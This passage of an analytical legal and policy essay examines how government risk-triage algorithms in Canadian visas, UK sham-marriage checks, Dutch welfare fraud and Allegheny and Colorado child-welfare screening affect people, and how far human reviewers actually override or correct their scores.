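Evidence is also hard to get. An applicant has to connect the technology to a particular flaw in the decision, but the rules are secret and IRCC deletes the Chinook material. Battista said the right way to seek missing records was to file a motion for the department to produce them. Mehrara's side thought this pointless because there was nothing left to produce. Later rulings have still required evidence. According to Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*, speculation about how officials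 used AI is not enough to overturn a decision.

There is a reasonable argument for the court's approach. Officers handle huge numbers of applications, and judicial review would become slow and expensive if every refusal led to an inquiry into software. A judge should also be able to overturn a bad decision for its own flaws, whatever tool the officer used. In *Khosravi*, a case Prehar discusses, the court said a decision might well be unreasonable if a tool had given the officer "a truncated vision of the application". A judge can sometimes spot this by comparing the file with the officer's reasons.

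Court review of an officer's reasons works as a check on triage when the tool hides something from the officer, because the reasons will probably overlook it too. It doesn't work when triage makes the officer read more carefully, because careful reading tends to produce better reasons for refusal. Refusals that follow the closest scrutiny may therefore be the hardest to challenge in court.

*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary on *Mehrara* from Administrative Law Matters, concludes that judicial review is not the best way to learn how the government uses technology, and suggests access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead. Tao's master's thesis, *Fair Process* (2025), goes further, arguing that failing to understand the process also weakens a court's review of the substance. Tao wants procedural protections written into Canada's immigration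 statute so that officials have to get the process right before anyone goes to court.

### A directive that covers assistance

The Canadian Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already requires federal departments to assess the impact of an automated system before using it, publish the results and give notice before decisions. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final one. An administrative decision is one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.

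This is much broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it does not require a decision to be solely automated or a score to play a decisive role. The guide includes sorting applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, which fairly describes the visitor-visa tiers. It excludes sorting by rules in legislation that need no judgement, such as rules based on an applicant's age or province.

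The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and older ones they have changed significantly. IRCC's triage dates from 2018, but extending it from China and India to the rest of the world changed the population it affected, which is one of the guide's examples of a significant change. IRCC published an impact assessment on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced the expansion.

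The assessment rated the system level 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, meaning moderate and reversible effects. At that level a department must, among other things, arrange a peer review, test for bias, and provide for human override and some form of recourse. For the peer review, IRCC published one that the National Research Council wrote in 2018. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) states that the review does not cover everything in the directive, which did not yet exist when the council wrote it.

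Whether the effects can be reversed depends on why the applicant wanted the visa. A tourist can usually apply again, but a later visa would be too late for the parents who hoped to be in Canada for a birth in November. The assessment form gives little room to explain such differences. Das and colleagues counted 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a written explanation.

Departments can meet their duties under the directive without telling an applicant much. She can learn from a published assessment that a system sorts visitor-visa applications, but not, for example, that it put her in Tier 3 because she had never travelled. If she doesn't know the reason, she can't correct a mistake in it.

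IRCC also reads the directive more narrowly for tools that only assign work. According to its *Uses of technology across the department*, a tool needs no impact assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client. The department therefore lists none for its study-permit triage, which uses rules that officers wrote. The British Home Office similarly argued that its visa tool only allocated applications. IRCC's reading is debatable, because the guide says the directive may cover a system that relies on criteria people developed using their own judgement, and deciding what makes an application complex seems to require judgement. IRCC can currently sort a student's application by complexity without publishing an assessment of how the sorting affects her chances of getting a permit.

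## Selected for investigation: British marriage checks and Dutch welfare fraud

Canada's triage affected how closely an officer read a visa application that somebody had to decide anyway. In fraud detection, authorities use profiling systems to select people for investigation. The British Home Office selects couples for sham-marriage investigations this way, and Dutch authorities have selected benefit claimants. Someone who is investigated and cleared gets what they asked for and has no refusal to challenge, but may already have waited weeks, answered questions about their relationship or gone without money.

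### How a couple gets a red rating

In British law, a sham marriage is one between two people who have no genuine relationship, at least one of whom is marrying to get round immigration controls. Since March 2015, registrars have had to refer a couple to the Home Office if either partner has limited or no immigration status, or cannot prove that they are exempt. The department at first sorted these referrals with a set of rules, then introduced a machine-learning tool in April 2019. Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, revealed the tool through freedom-of-information requests.

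The tool sorts each couple into one of two triage groups, green or red. Green means the Home Office has no interest in investigating the couple for now, and red means it should look further. Staff guidance also calls them "pass" and "fail".

Legal Action Group, a publisher for lawyers, identifies the tool as a random forest. A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a different random selection of past cases, and combines their results. It often predicts better than a single tree, but nobody can trace how it reached a result from start to finish, as they could with the one tree that Canada's immigration department chose to keep.

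The tool originally used eight criteria, and the Home Office has disclosed three: the registrar's observations of unusual behaviour, the number of journeys the couple have made together, and their age difference. In an equality impact assessment, which considers how the tool might affect different groups, the department described features about the couple's interactions as the most powerful. By early 2023 the tool used six criteria. The Home Office did not explain when or why it had changed them, so some of the three it disclosed may no longer be in use.

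The tool learned from earlier referrals and their outcomes. Reuben Binns, who with Michael Veale had asked where the law should locate "the decision", gave evidence for Public Law Project about how bias could enter. If investigators had distrusted couples with a ten-year age gap more than couples with a five-year gap, they would have investigated the first group more rigorously and declared more of those marriages shams. The records would then seem to justify their distrust. Binns also pointed out that a large age gap might be a warning sign in most couples but ordinary in a minority community. A model that is accurate on average could be wrong about that community most of the time.

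The software covers only England and Wales. Staff sort referrals from Scotland and Northern Ireland by hand, using the same risk factors. A couple in Glasgow who fail this manual triage face much the same consequences as a couple in Leeds who fail the automated one.

### What follows a red rating

Couples normally have to wait 28 days between giving notice and marrying. If the Home Office decides to investigate, the wait becomes 70 days, according to *Marriage investigations (accessible)* (2025), its current guidance for enforcement staff. Both partners receive a letter listing what they must do. An officer interviews them, normally separately, and can ask for documents and photographs.

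At the end of the investigation, the officer assesses separately whether the couple complied with it and whether their relationship is genuine. Compliance determines whether they can marry on the notice they gave. A couple who are plainly in love but miss an interview without a reasonable excuse could have to start again with a new notice, although the guidance tells officers not to be inflexible about missing documents that would make no real difference. A couple who comply fully can marry even if the officer thinks the marriage is a sham, but the officer may then try to have one of them removed from the country.

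openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks* gives figures for 2016 to 2022. Registrars referred 107,432 cases, and the Home Office extended the notice period in about 15,000 of them. It found 1,319 marriages to be shams. The article presents this as 1.2 per cent of referrals, but nobody investigated most of the referred couples, so that percentage can't show how many of them were genuine. It is more useful to compare the shams with the investigations. Assuming that all 1,319 came from the extended cases, about 9 per cent of investigations found a sham and some 13,700 did not.

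The article comes close to calling all of those 13,700 couples wrongly investigated, which is too strong. The Home Office has to show that a sham is more likely than not, so some couples may have been planning sham marriages that it couldn't prove. Others gave up on marrying, and staff must record couples who withdraw as having failed to comply. The figures also combine the years before and after the tool was introduced, so they don't measure its accuracy. Still, most couples who went through an investigation had no finding made against their relationship.

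The effects on couples varied. One couple in their fifties, together for a decade, spent years contesting the Home Office's accusation, and the man, a Canadian, could not work in the meantime. They won at a tribunal and received an apology in March 2019. The tool came into use a month later, so their case shows how an accusation can affect a couple but is not evidence of the tool's effects.

Investigations can also find unrelated problems. openDemocracy counted 2,211 deportations after referrals, well above the number of sham marriages. Not all of these deportations are effects of triage, because the Home Office can act against an immigration offender it notices in a referral whether or not it investigates the marriage.

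For most couples, the clearest effect is the extra 42 days they must wait. This is probably a legal effect, rather than a similarly significant one like a jobseeker's loss of a training course. A couple may marry after 28 days if the registrar has no objection, unless the Home Office decides to investigate. That decision changes when they are legally free to marry, even if every officer they meet later believes them.

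### Who decides to investigate

Under section 48 of the Immigration Act 2014, an official may investigate a couple only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a sham marriage or civil partnership. The Home Office's *Marriage and civil partnership referral and investigation scheme* (2025) describes the sorting as "mainly automated" but requires a trained decision-maker to assess each suspect case manually, using all the information on the couple. The tool may not directly make the decision to investigate.

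This may not always have been so. The equality assessment seemed to indicate that nobody reviewed some of the red cases before an investigation began. In 2023 the Home Office told Public Law Project that manual review of every red case had been mandatory since "at least the end of 2021", but this does not cover the tool's first two years and more of use. Staff guidance dated 30 December 2021 still said that the notice period "will be extended" after a fail, while the current version says it "may be extended" after a decision-maker's scrutiny.

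If some couples went straight from a red rating to an investigation, software alone extended their wait to marry. Article 22 would clearly apply to that decision, which would probably also be unlawful under section 48.

Since then, much has depended on how often reviewers reject a red rating, and the Home Office does not appear to have published that figure. The guidance suggests that reviewers may find it hard to disagree. A fail is supposed to indicate factors "raising a reasonable suspicion that the relationship is not genuine", but the reviewer's job is to decide whether there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. The label already gives the legal answer, so a reviewer who disagrees has to decide that the label is wrong. Advisers using AMAS, the Austrian job-chances system, at least received a probability and could decide for themselves what it meant.

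The guidance allows reviewers to consider the resources available and to pick the investigations likely to have the most impact, even if suspicion is stronger in other cases. They can therefore drop a red case for reasons unrelated to its merits. A high rate of dropped cases might show that the office was short of investigators, not that anybody had corrected the tool. The rate would be good evidence of independent judgement only if the Home Office recorded why reviewers dropped each case.

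### Failure rates by nationality

The equality assessment included a graph of how often couples failed triage, by the nationality of either partner. Joseph Tomlinson, a professor of public law, described it in a statement for Public Law Project. Couples that included a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian failed between 20 and 25 per cent of the time, compared with around 15 per cent for couples including a Pakistani and 10 per cent for those including an Indian. Bulgarians and Greeks appeared in fewer than 500 marriages, but the Romanian, Albanian, Pakistani and Indian groups each had more than about 1,250, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences among those four.

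Sources disagree about whether the tool uses nationality. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021), citing the equality assessment, reports that triage uses nationality data but that nationality alone does not determine the result. Binns and Tomlinson read the same assessment as stating that nationality is not an input. The 2025 scheme guidance does not allow nationality in the risk profiles unless a minister authorises it. Even without nationality as an input, the tool could still treat nationalities differently, because shared flights, age gaps and registrars' impressions can all vary with nationality.

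Tomlinson also compared the failures with each nationality's share of the migrant population and suggested that the two might match in a consistent system. This comparison is weak, as he partly acknowledged, because nationalities differ in how many people marry in Britain and how many of those need a referral. The graph already accounts for these differences by counting failures among referred couples.

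Part of the pattern may have an innocent explanation. Three of the four nationalities with the highest rates are EU nationalities, and until July 2021 an EU citizen's own status did not require a referral. A Greek in the graph was therefore usually marrying someone from outside Europe with limited status. At the time, marrying an EU citizen could give that person residence rights without meeting the ordinary immigration rules, which would have made such marriages attractive to people arranging shams. But this doesn't explain the Albanian rate, and the Home Office has not published evidence that the rates of actual shams differ in the same way.

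The results of the investigations would help show whether the tool's ratings reflect a real difference between nationalities. Suppose 1,000 couples from each of two nationalities go through triage, and the tool rates 200 of the first and 100 of the second red. If investigators find 36 sham marriages in the first group and 18 in the second, 18 per cent of investigations succeed in both, and the ratings appear to reflect a real difference. If they find 18 in each, only 9 per cent of the first group's investigations succeed, so the tool is probably sending those couples to interview on weaker grounds. But this test assumes that investigators are equally sceptical of everyone they interview.

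openDemocracy reports another finding by Public Law Project, that marriages involving an Albanian were almost twice as likely to be investigated as those involving a Bangladeshi, the next highest nationality. This is about investigations, not red ratings, and the ranking differs from the one in the graph. The two sets of figures may cover different periods, or reviewers may be changing the pattern that the tool produces.

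### Two appeals about a list of criteria

Public Law Project asked to see the undisclosed criteria. The Home Office refused, arguing that people organising sham marriages would use the criteria to avoid detection, and the Information Commissioner agreed. The charity appealed, but both appeals were about freedom of information, so neither tribunal had to decide whether the tool was lawful.

The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). It accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", meaning that a neutral-looking process puts some nationalities at a disadvantage. That can be lawful if the Home Office can justify it, and the tribunal did not rule on justification. The tribunal doubted that the criteria would help anyone understand the problem, because registrars' referrals could be discriminatory too. But Binns had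 explained in his evidence that the inputs are needed to work out why a model disadvantages a group and whether other inputs would disadvantage it less.

The tribunal also remarked that the process was not solely automated, since a registrar starts it and the triage only determines whether to investigate. In its view, the couple were affected by the outcome of the investigation, "not the triage criteria itself". This single-decision reading fits the case badly, because the extra 42 days begin with the decision to investigate, whatever the outcome. The registrar's role is also weak support for the claim that the process was not solely automated, because the law requires her to refer nearly all of these couples and she has no say in their rating.

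Other parts of the ruling are hard to reconcile with this one. The tribunal agreed with Public Law Project that the tool operates as "an autonomous computerised decision-making system". It also thought secrecy mattered less because Article 15 of the GDPR, the provision OQ used against SCHUFA, lets individuals ask for information about the logic of automated decisions. But the duty to explain is tied to automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. If the process is not solely automated, a couple may not be entitled to the explanation the tribunal relied on.

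In its next appeal, the charity made the related argument that exemptions for immigration and crime effectively exclude the right anyway. The judge in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) accepted that the lower tribunal should have dealt with those exemptions. He still dismissed the appeal, because the point had not been decisive and the evidence allowed the rest of the tribunal's reasoning about disclosure.

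The 2023 remarks therefore carry little weight on Article 22. The tribunal made them in passing while balancing the public interest in disclosure, and ten months later the SCHUFA judgment reached a different conclusion on the same kind of argument. That judgment does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

### The challenge to the tool itself

On 16 February 2023, two weeks after the first ruling, Public Law Project sent the Home Office a letter threatening judicial review. The charity's complaint this time was that the tool appeared to discriminate indirectly by nationality, that the department had not met its equality duty, and that the secrecy broke data protection rules. It added that if nobody reviewed some of the red cases, the Home Office had handed an algorithm a decision that Parliament had given to the Home Secretary and her officials.

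The correspondence that followed revealed the mandatory reviews and the cut from eight criteria to six. This weakened the last argument for current cases and showed that the charity's knowledge of the tool was partly out of date. No judgment on the tool's legality appears to have followed. The couples are poorly placed to bring a case because the letter announcing an investigation does not tell them that software played a part.

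The tool still seems to be in use. The Home Office's current guidance, updated in May 2026, describes the triage and its pass and fail outcomes. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, lists red and green flagging of marriages among the systems the government is using or trying out.

The department did withdraw its visa streaming tool in 2020. Campaigners quoted in ITPro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims* had compared its green, yellow and red streams to a fast lane, a slow lane and a "full digital pat-down". But the department still sorts applications. Since April 2025, all family visa applications have gone through a system that the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (family migration) (CARS(FM)) (accessible)* (2025) describes as semi-automated. It marks an application complex if, for instance,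 the applicant answers yes to a question about criminality. If an application has no such sign and no single strong point in its favour, it must match all 11 items on a list of favourable attributes to count as non-complex.

Junior staff handle only non-complex applications, which they may grant but not refuse. If they have doubts, they must pass the application to a senior colleague. The Home Office says that the system does not use nationality or machine learning and does not make decisions. The department instructs staff not to let the routing influence them. But staff enter the result in the case system in a field called "Change risk rating", so an officer who receives a complex case can see how it was classified, and the word "risk" suggests danger more than complicated paperwork.

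### SyRI: a report that someone is worth investigating

The Dutch system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) produced a risk report from each search instead of a colour. It had a statutory basis from 2014. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and others could request a SyRI project, usually covering a neighbourhood, and pool their data for it. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data, including work, housing, debts, benefits and education.

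An intermediary body combined the files, replaced names and identification numbers with codes, and ran them through a risk model. Only the people who matched the model's indicators were then identified again. For example, a woman might claim benefit as a single person living alone while the address where she is registered uses almost no water. She may live with a partner elsewhere, or she may spend most nights looking after her mother. Analysts at the social affairs inspectorate examined the matches and removed those they thought mistaken. The minister issued a risk report for each remaining match, meaning that the person was worth investigating for possible fraud or breach of the rules.

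After a risk report, an agency still had to investigate before it could cut someone's benefit, and it might decide not to investigate. However, the report could be kept in a register for up to two years, and the agencies in the project could use it for up to 20 months. The law did not require anyone to tell the person it concerned about the report.

Civil-society groups and a trade union sued the Dutch state, and the District Court of The Hague gave judgment on 5 February 2020. The court held that a risk report has no legal effect in itself but does have a similarly significant effect on the private life of the person it concerns. It expressly left open whether SyRI involved automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR and, if so, whether an exception applied. It did not need to settle those questions to decide whether the legislation respected the right to private life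 under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. People sometimes cite the case as a ruling that SyRI broke Article 22 because the court borrowed the wording "similarly significant" from the GDPR.

The court found that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance and had no binding effect. It accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how the system reached its results or whether it discriminated. The court thought discrimination was a real danger because SyRI had been used in poorer districts. The state did not appeal.

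The judgment is still the clearest support in these cases for treating selection as an effect in itself. Under it, a report could significantly affect a person who had never seen it, even if nobody had acted on it. The judgment does not show how Article 22 would have applied to the analysts, who worked between the software's match and the report. On paper, SyRI therefore had a human check before the effect began. Answering that question would have required finding out how many matches the analysts removed and whether they could see enough to recognise a mistake.

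### Childcare benefit: a reviewer who did not know why

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a risk classification model on applications for childcare benefit. The model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and scored each new application or change for the risk that it contained errors. Staff manually reviewed the highest-scoring files. Because the office could review only a limited number, a family's chance of selection depended on other applications' scores as well as its own.

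Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewers were not told why the model had given a file a high risk score, so they had to find out for themselves what might be wrong with it.

The Dutch reviewer knew that the system had flagged a family as suspicious but not why, which is probably worse than knowing either more or less. Canadian visa officers do not receive the triage system's analysis, so they can try to read each file without a prior opinion. Austria's employment advisers could read an explanation and see, for example, that an old health problem accounted for a low score. If a mistyped income had caused the Dutch score, the reviewer could not recognise the error and close the file. If she found nothing wrong, she could not tell whether the family was honest or she had missed something.

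One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, because the office did not need it to assess the risk of errors. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data. The reviewers could hardly have noticed the problem, since nobody showed them which indicators had raised a score.

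Selection could be expensive for families. According to Amnesty, the office suspended payments to some of them while it investigated, and parents who had relied on the money still owed their childcare bills. If a reviewer found even a small error, such as an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, the office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted that practice until October 2019.

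Tens of thousands of families suffered in a national scandal that led the government to resign in January 2021. The risk model was responsible for only part of this, by helping to determine which families a harsh system examined. Many of the best-known victims came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency. The repayments were severe because of how officials and judges read the law, so a family selected on an official's hunch would have faced the same demand.

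### When the human comes too late

In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens opened a consultation on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention, written for organisations that use algorithms in decisions about people. According to the guidance, meaningful intervention depends on the reviewer's knowledge and authority, and also on the design of the tool, the working process and how the organisation supervises it. A capable employee may be unable to intervene properly if she is short of time or the screen does not show clearly what the system has done.

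By that standard, the childcare reviewers were badly equipped, because the system did not give them the information they needed to question it. But better information would have helped them mainly with the decision at the end of the review, since the system had already selected the family before a reviewer opened the file. If a family's payments stopped during the inquiry, a careful and well-informed reviewer could shorten the harm but not prevent it.

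Human review can protect people from wrongful selection only if it happens before the inquiry starts to burden them. Britain's manual review happens early enough, between the red rating and the letter to the couple. SyRI's analysts also reviewed cases early enough. For both systems, evidence of how often the review stopped a case, and why, is missing, so it is unclear whether the review worked.

### Every authority has to check someone

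A good reply to all of this is that no authority can investigate everybody, and one that investigated nobody would invite fraud. Authorities therefore have to choose whom to investigate, and choosing at random would also burden innocent people, probably more of them.

For example, suppose 10,000 families claim a benefit, 500 of the claims are wrong, and the office can check 500. If it chooses at random, it can expect to find 25 wrong claims and trouble 475 families whose claims were correct. Now suppose a model identifies 1,000 families of a certain type, 200 of whose claims are wrong, and the office checks 500 of them at random. It can then expect to find four times as many wrong claims, 100, and trouble only 400 families whose claims were correct.

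However, the model distributes checks very unequally among families with correct claims. Under random selection, each of these families has a 5 per cent chance of a check. With the model, the 800 who belong to the selected type have a 50 per cent chance and the rest have none. If the office repeats this every year, an honest family of that type can expect a check every second year for as long as it claims, while other families with equally correct claims are never checked. If most families of that type are poor or foreign, the office needs a much better justification than its overall success rate.

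An office that checks only the families its model selects also never learns about the 300 wrong claims among the other 9,000, and the model's next version will be trained on records in which those families appear honest. Using even 50 of the 500 checks for a random sample would begin to show what the model misses. It would also let the office compare the errors reviewers find in files they believe are risky with those they find in similar files chosen at random.

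Britain can't do this with full marriage investigations, because section 48 requires reasonable grounds for suspicion in each case. That is a sensible protection for couples, but it means the Home Office could test its green ratings only by having staff read a sample of those files without contacting anyone.

The reply about limited resources is strongest when the check is mild. A letter asking for a childcare invoice takes an honest family an evening to answer, and treating every such letter as a significant effect would be excessive. But some investigations postpone a wedding or stop a payment, and the need to choose someone does not explain why the person chosen should face that before anyone has found anything wrong. The Dutch benefits office could have selected the same families, checked the same papers and kept paying them until it found an error.

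## Child-protection calls in Allegheny County: a case where staff departed from the score

Since August 2016, the child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The county has let outside researchers measure how often staff depart from the tool's score, a rate that is unknown for the British marriage tool and SyRI. The GDPR does not apply there, but the county's records are unusually good evidence of what people do when they see a score and make the final decision themselves.

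### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, relatives and police officers phone a hotline when they are worried about a child. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate some reports, including those alleging abuse. For others, such as reports of inadequate housing or poor hygiene, the county can choose whether to send an investigator. Its staff make up to 16,000 of these choices a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to the department's director, Erin Dalton, quoted by NCJA, an American criminal-justice association.

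*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A call screener talks to the caller, gathers information about the family, assesses the danger and recommends whether to investigate. She then runs the tool and passes her report and the score to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

The tool produces a score from 1 to 20 using administrative records, such as earlier reports about the family, criminal history and use of mental health services. It does not use what the caller said. The first version had two models. One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would be in foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave to any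 child in the call.

The county later dropped the first prediction, because people may report a family again for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). This differs somewhat from the chance that the child will come to harm, because harm may go undiscovered and officials may be quicker to remove children from some families than from others. Like Canada's visa rules, the tool partly predicts what officials will do.

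### Advice and default

An ordinary score, such as 11, is advice that staff can weigh as they like, and they still have to decide whether to investigate. But in the first version, the software flagged a call as a "mandatory screen-in" if the foster-care model gave any child a score of 18 or more. Despite the name, a supervisor could still decide against investigating, but she had to document her reasons.

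The county now has two such defaults, which are the triage groups in this case. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, staff see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the application preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven, staff see "low-risk protocol" and the application preselects no investigation. Supervisors can override either default.

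With a default, something happens to the family even if nobody thinks about the case. A supervisor short of time can let the preselected answer stand, much as a Polish counsellor could accept a computed profile without typing a justification. Mistakes from the low-risk default are also easy to miss, because a neglected eight-year-old whose case the county closes probably won't complain, while a family facing an unnecessary investigation may.

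De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, measured how much the first version changed decisions. They identified calls from before the launch that would have qualified for the flag. Staff had investigated 58 per cent of those calls, and they investigated 71 per cent of the calls that qualified after the launch. The researchers found no change in policy or in the mix of calls that would explain the rise. So staff would have investigated about 58 of every 100 such calls without the tool, and the tool added about 13. The credit cases had no similar before-and-after comparison.

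Staff still investigated around 45 per cent of calls overall, so they were investigating fewer of the low- and medium-scoring ones. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, found that investigations were similarly concentrated among high-scoring calls under a later version of the tool. The chance of an investigation rose by about two percentage points overall, mostly because of children under the high-risk protocol. The researchers warn that the county changed other policies at the same time and that the pandemic complicates the comparison.

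Neither study separates the effect of the default from the effect of a high score, since families near the top of the scale get both. Comparing calls just below the cutoff with calls just above it would help, because their scores are nearly the same but only the calls above it have the default.

Staff often overrode the flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66 per cent of flagged calls and set aside the other 34 per cent. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors declined to investigate 21 per cent of flagged children. The studies cover different periods, and the first counts calls while the second counts children. Both figures are far above the override rate in Poland's job centres, which stayed below 4 per cent.

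### When the screen showed the wrong score

Staff can be wrong to override a score, so a high override rate does not show that they overrode the right cases. A technical fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues examine this. For more than a year after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zero. If a mother had five earlier reports, the model might receive a count of zero, and her children's score would be too low. A screener who opened the family's records would still see all five. Other errors pushed scores up.

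The researchers recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff had seen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families with an open investigation, which left 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

Staff investigated calls showing the same score at different rates depending on the correct score, so they were not simply following the screen. Among calls showing a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. When a call should have had the flag, staff were about as likely to investigate it regardless of what the screen showed, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

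Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the calls that wrongly carried the flag, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged calls. Some of these families may have deserved a visit anyway, because a call that should have scored 17 is still not low-risk. The figures can't show how many investigations the false flags caused.

The study shows that people who had formed their own view of a family often kept it when the software disagreed, which is relevant to concerns about automation bias. It doesn't show that staff detected the errors. A screener could have recommended an investigation of the mother with five reports after reading the records and listening to the caller, without suspecting a fault.

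The study also measures good judgement by agreement with the corrected score, which can be wrong too. Investigators' later decisions give the corrected score some support. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators never see the score, so they weren't following it, although they may have relied on the same family history that the score uses.

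The recalculated scores sometimes included details that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. If an investigation uncovered such a detail, the family's recalculated score could have risen because staff had investigated, which would make their decision look wiser than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the faulty queries, which is plausible because so many of the wrong values were zeros.

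### The racial gap, with staff and without them

Cheng and colleagues examined whether staff made the tool's decisions more or less equal between Black and white children. They compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool decided alone and every call scoring 15 or more was investigated. They reported a racial gap in investigation rates of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it.

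Those numbers are out of date. The county told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and sent them a new set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the full analysis with the new data. The table gives the corrected shares of children in calls where staff had a choice.

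| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (invented policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The conclusion that staff "reduced" the gap rests on comparing their decisions with an automated policy that nobody adopted. The gap hardly changed from the one in their own earlier decisions. Staff kept most of the tool's disparity from reaching families, which matters to a county considering automating the choice to save money, but this doesn't show that they made child protection more equal.

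The size of the hypothetical gap also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 15, following the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59 per cent of these children, while staff investigated 47 per cent. If only the children who qualified for the mandatory flag had been investigated, the gap would have been 11.7 points. That is still wider than the gap under staff decisions, so the direction of the finding looks solid even if 17.9 points overstates its size.

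The correction also reversed the result on accuracy. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff in the original analysis, but staff were 2 points more accurate in the new one. The researchers now think neither can be called more accurate. Accuracy is hard to define here because a decision to investigate can lead to the removal that the tool predicts. Equal rates aren't necessarily fair either, since more children in one group may need help.

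Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021, and their research suggests how staff narrowed the gap. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs. This worker thought a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If old convictions are more common in the records of Black families, ignoring them would narrow the gap without anyone thinking about race.

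Rittenhouse (2026) instead uses the tool's introduction to estimate its effect, and finds that it narrowed the gap between Black and white children in both screening decisions and removals from home. According to the county's 2024 review, which draws on an earlier version of that research, the screening gap among the highest-risk calls fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points. This is consistent with the small change in the table, which covers calls at all risk levels and only compares the years before and after the tool was introduced.

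### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of this shows whether children were any safer. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, revised February 2026). The Allegheny department identifies the county as Larimer. The team behind the Allegheny tool had built a similar one there, also with scores from 1 to 20. But the Colorado county had no high-score default, and groups of about five workers discussed each report until they agreed.

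Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly divided households into two sets. Staff could look up the score during their discussion for one set, while the same screen showed no score for the other. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers used hospital records to see what happened to them later. Staff noted down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

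Children whose scores were available had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions with injuries, roughly 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a small improvement that chance would match or exceed about 5 times in 100 if the score made no difference. Hospital visits are only a proxy for maltreatment, because children also get hurt by accident.

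Surprisingly, staff seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, rather than by following the scores. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the tool, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6 per cent when it was not. Children whom staff decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when the score was available.

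The discussion notes show that teams with access to the score more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new or old. Grimon and Mills suggest, as a possible explanation, that the score summarised the family's history and so freed people to think about how the current allegation fitted into it. They can't rule out that any reminder to consider the family's past would have had some of the same effect.

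This makes override rates harder to use as evidence. A score can influence who gets a visit even if staff follow it no more often than they would by chance. An auditor who only counted how often staff in Colorado agreed with the score might conclude that they ignored the tool, even though seeing it probably changed which families they visited.

Grimon and Mills also considered what a mandatory rule like Allegheny's would have added. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the group without the tool and about 0.1 above in the group with it. Staff who were free to ignore the score had apparently already found most of the children such a rule was meant to catch. However, this estimate comes from a small part of the sample, and nobody tested the rule itself.

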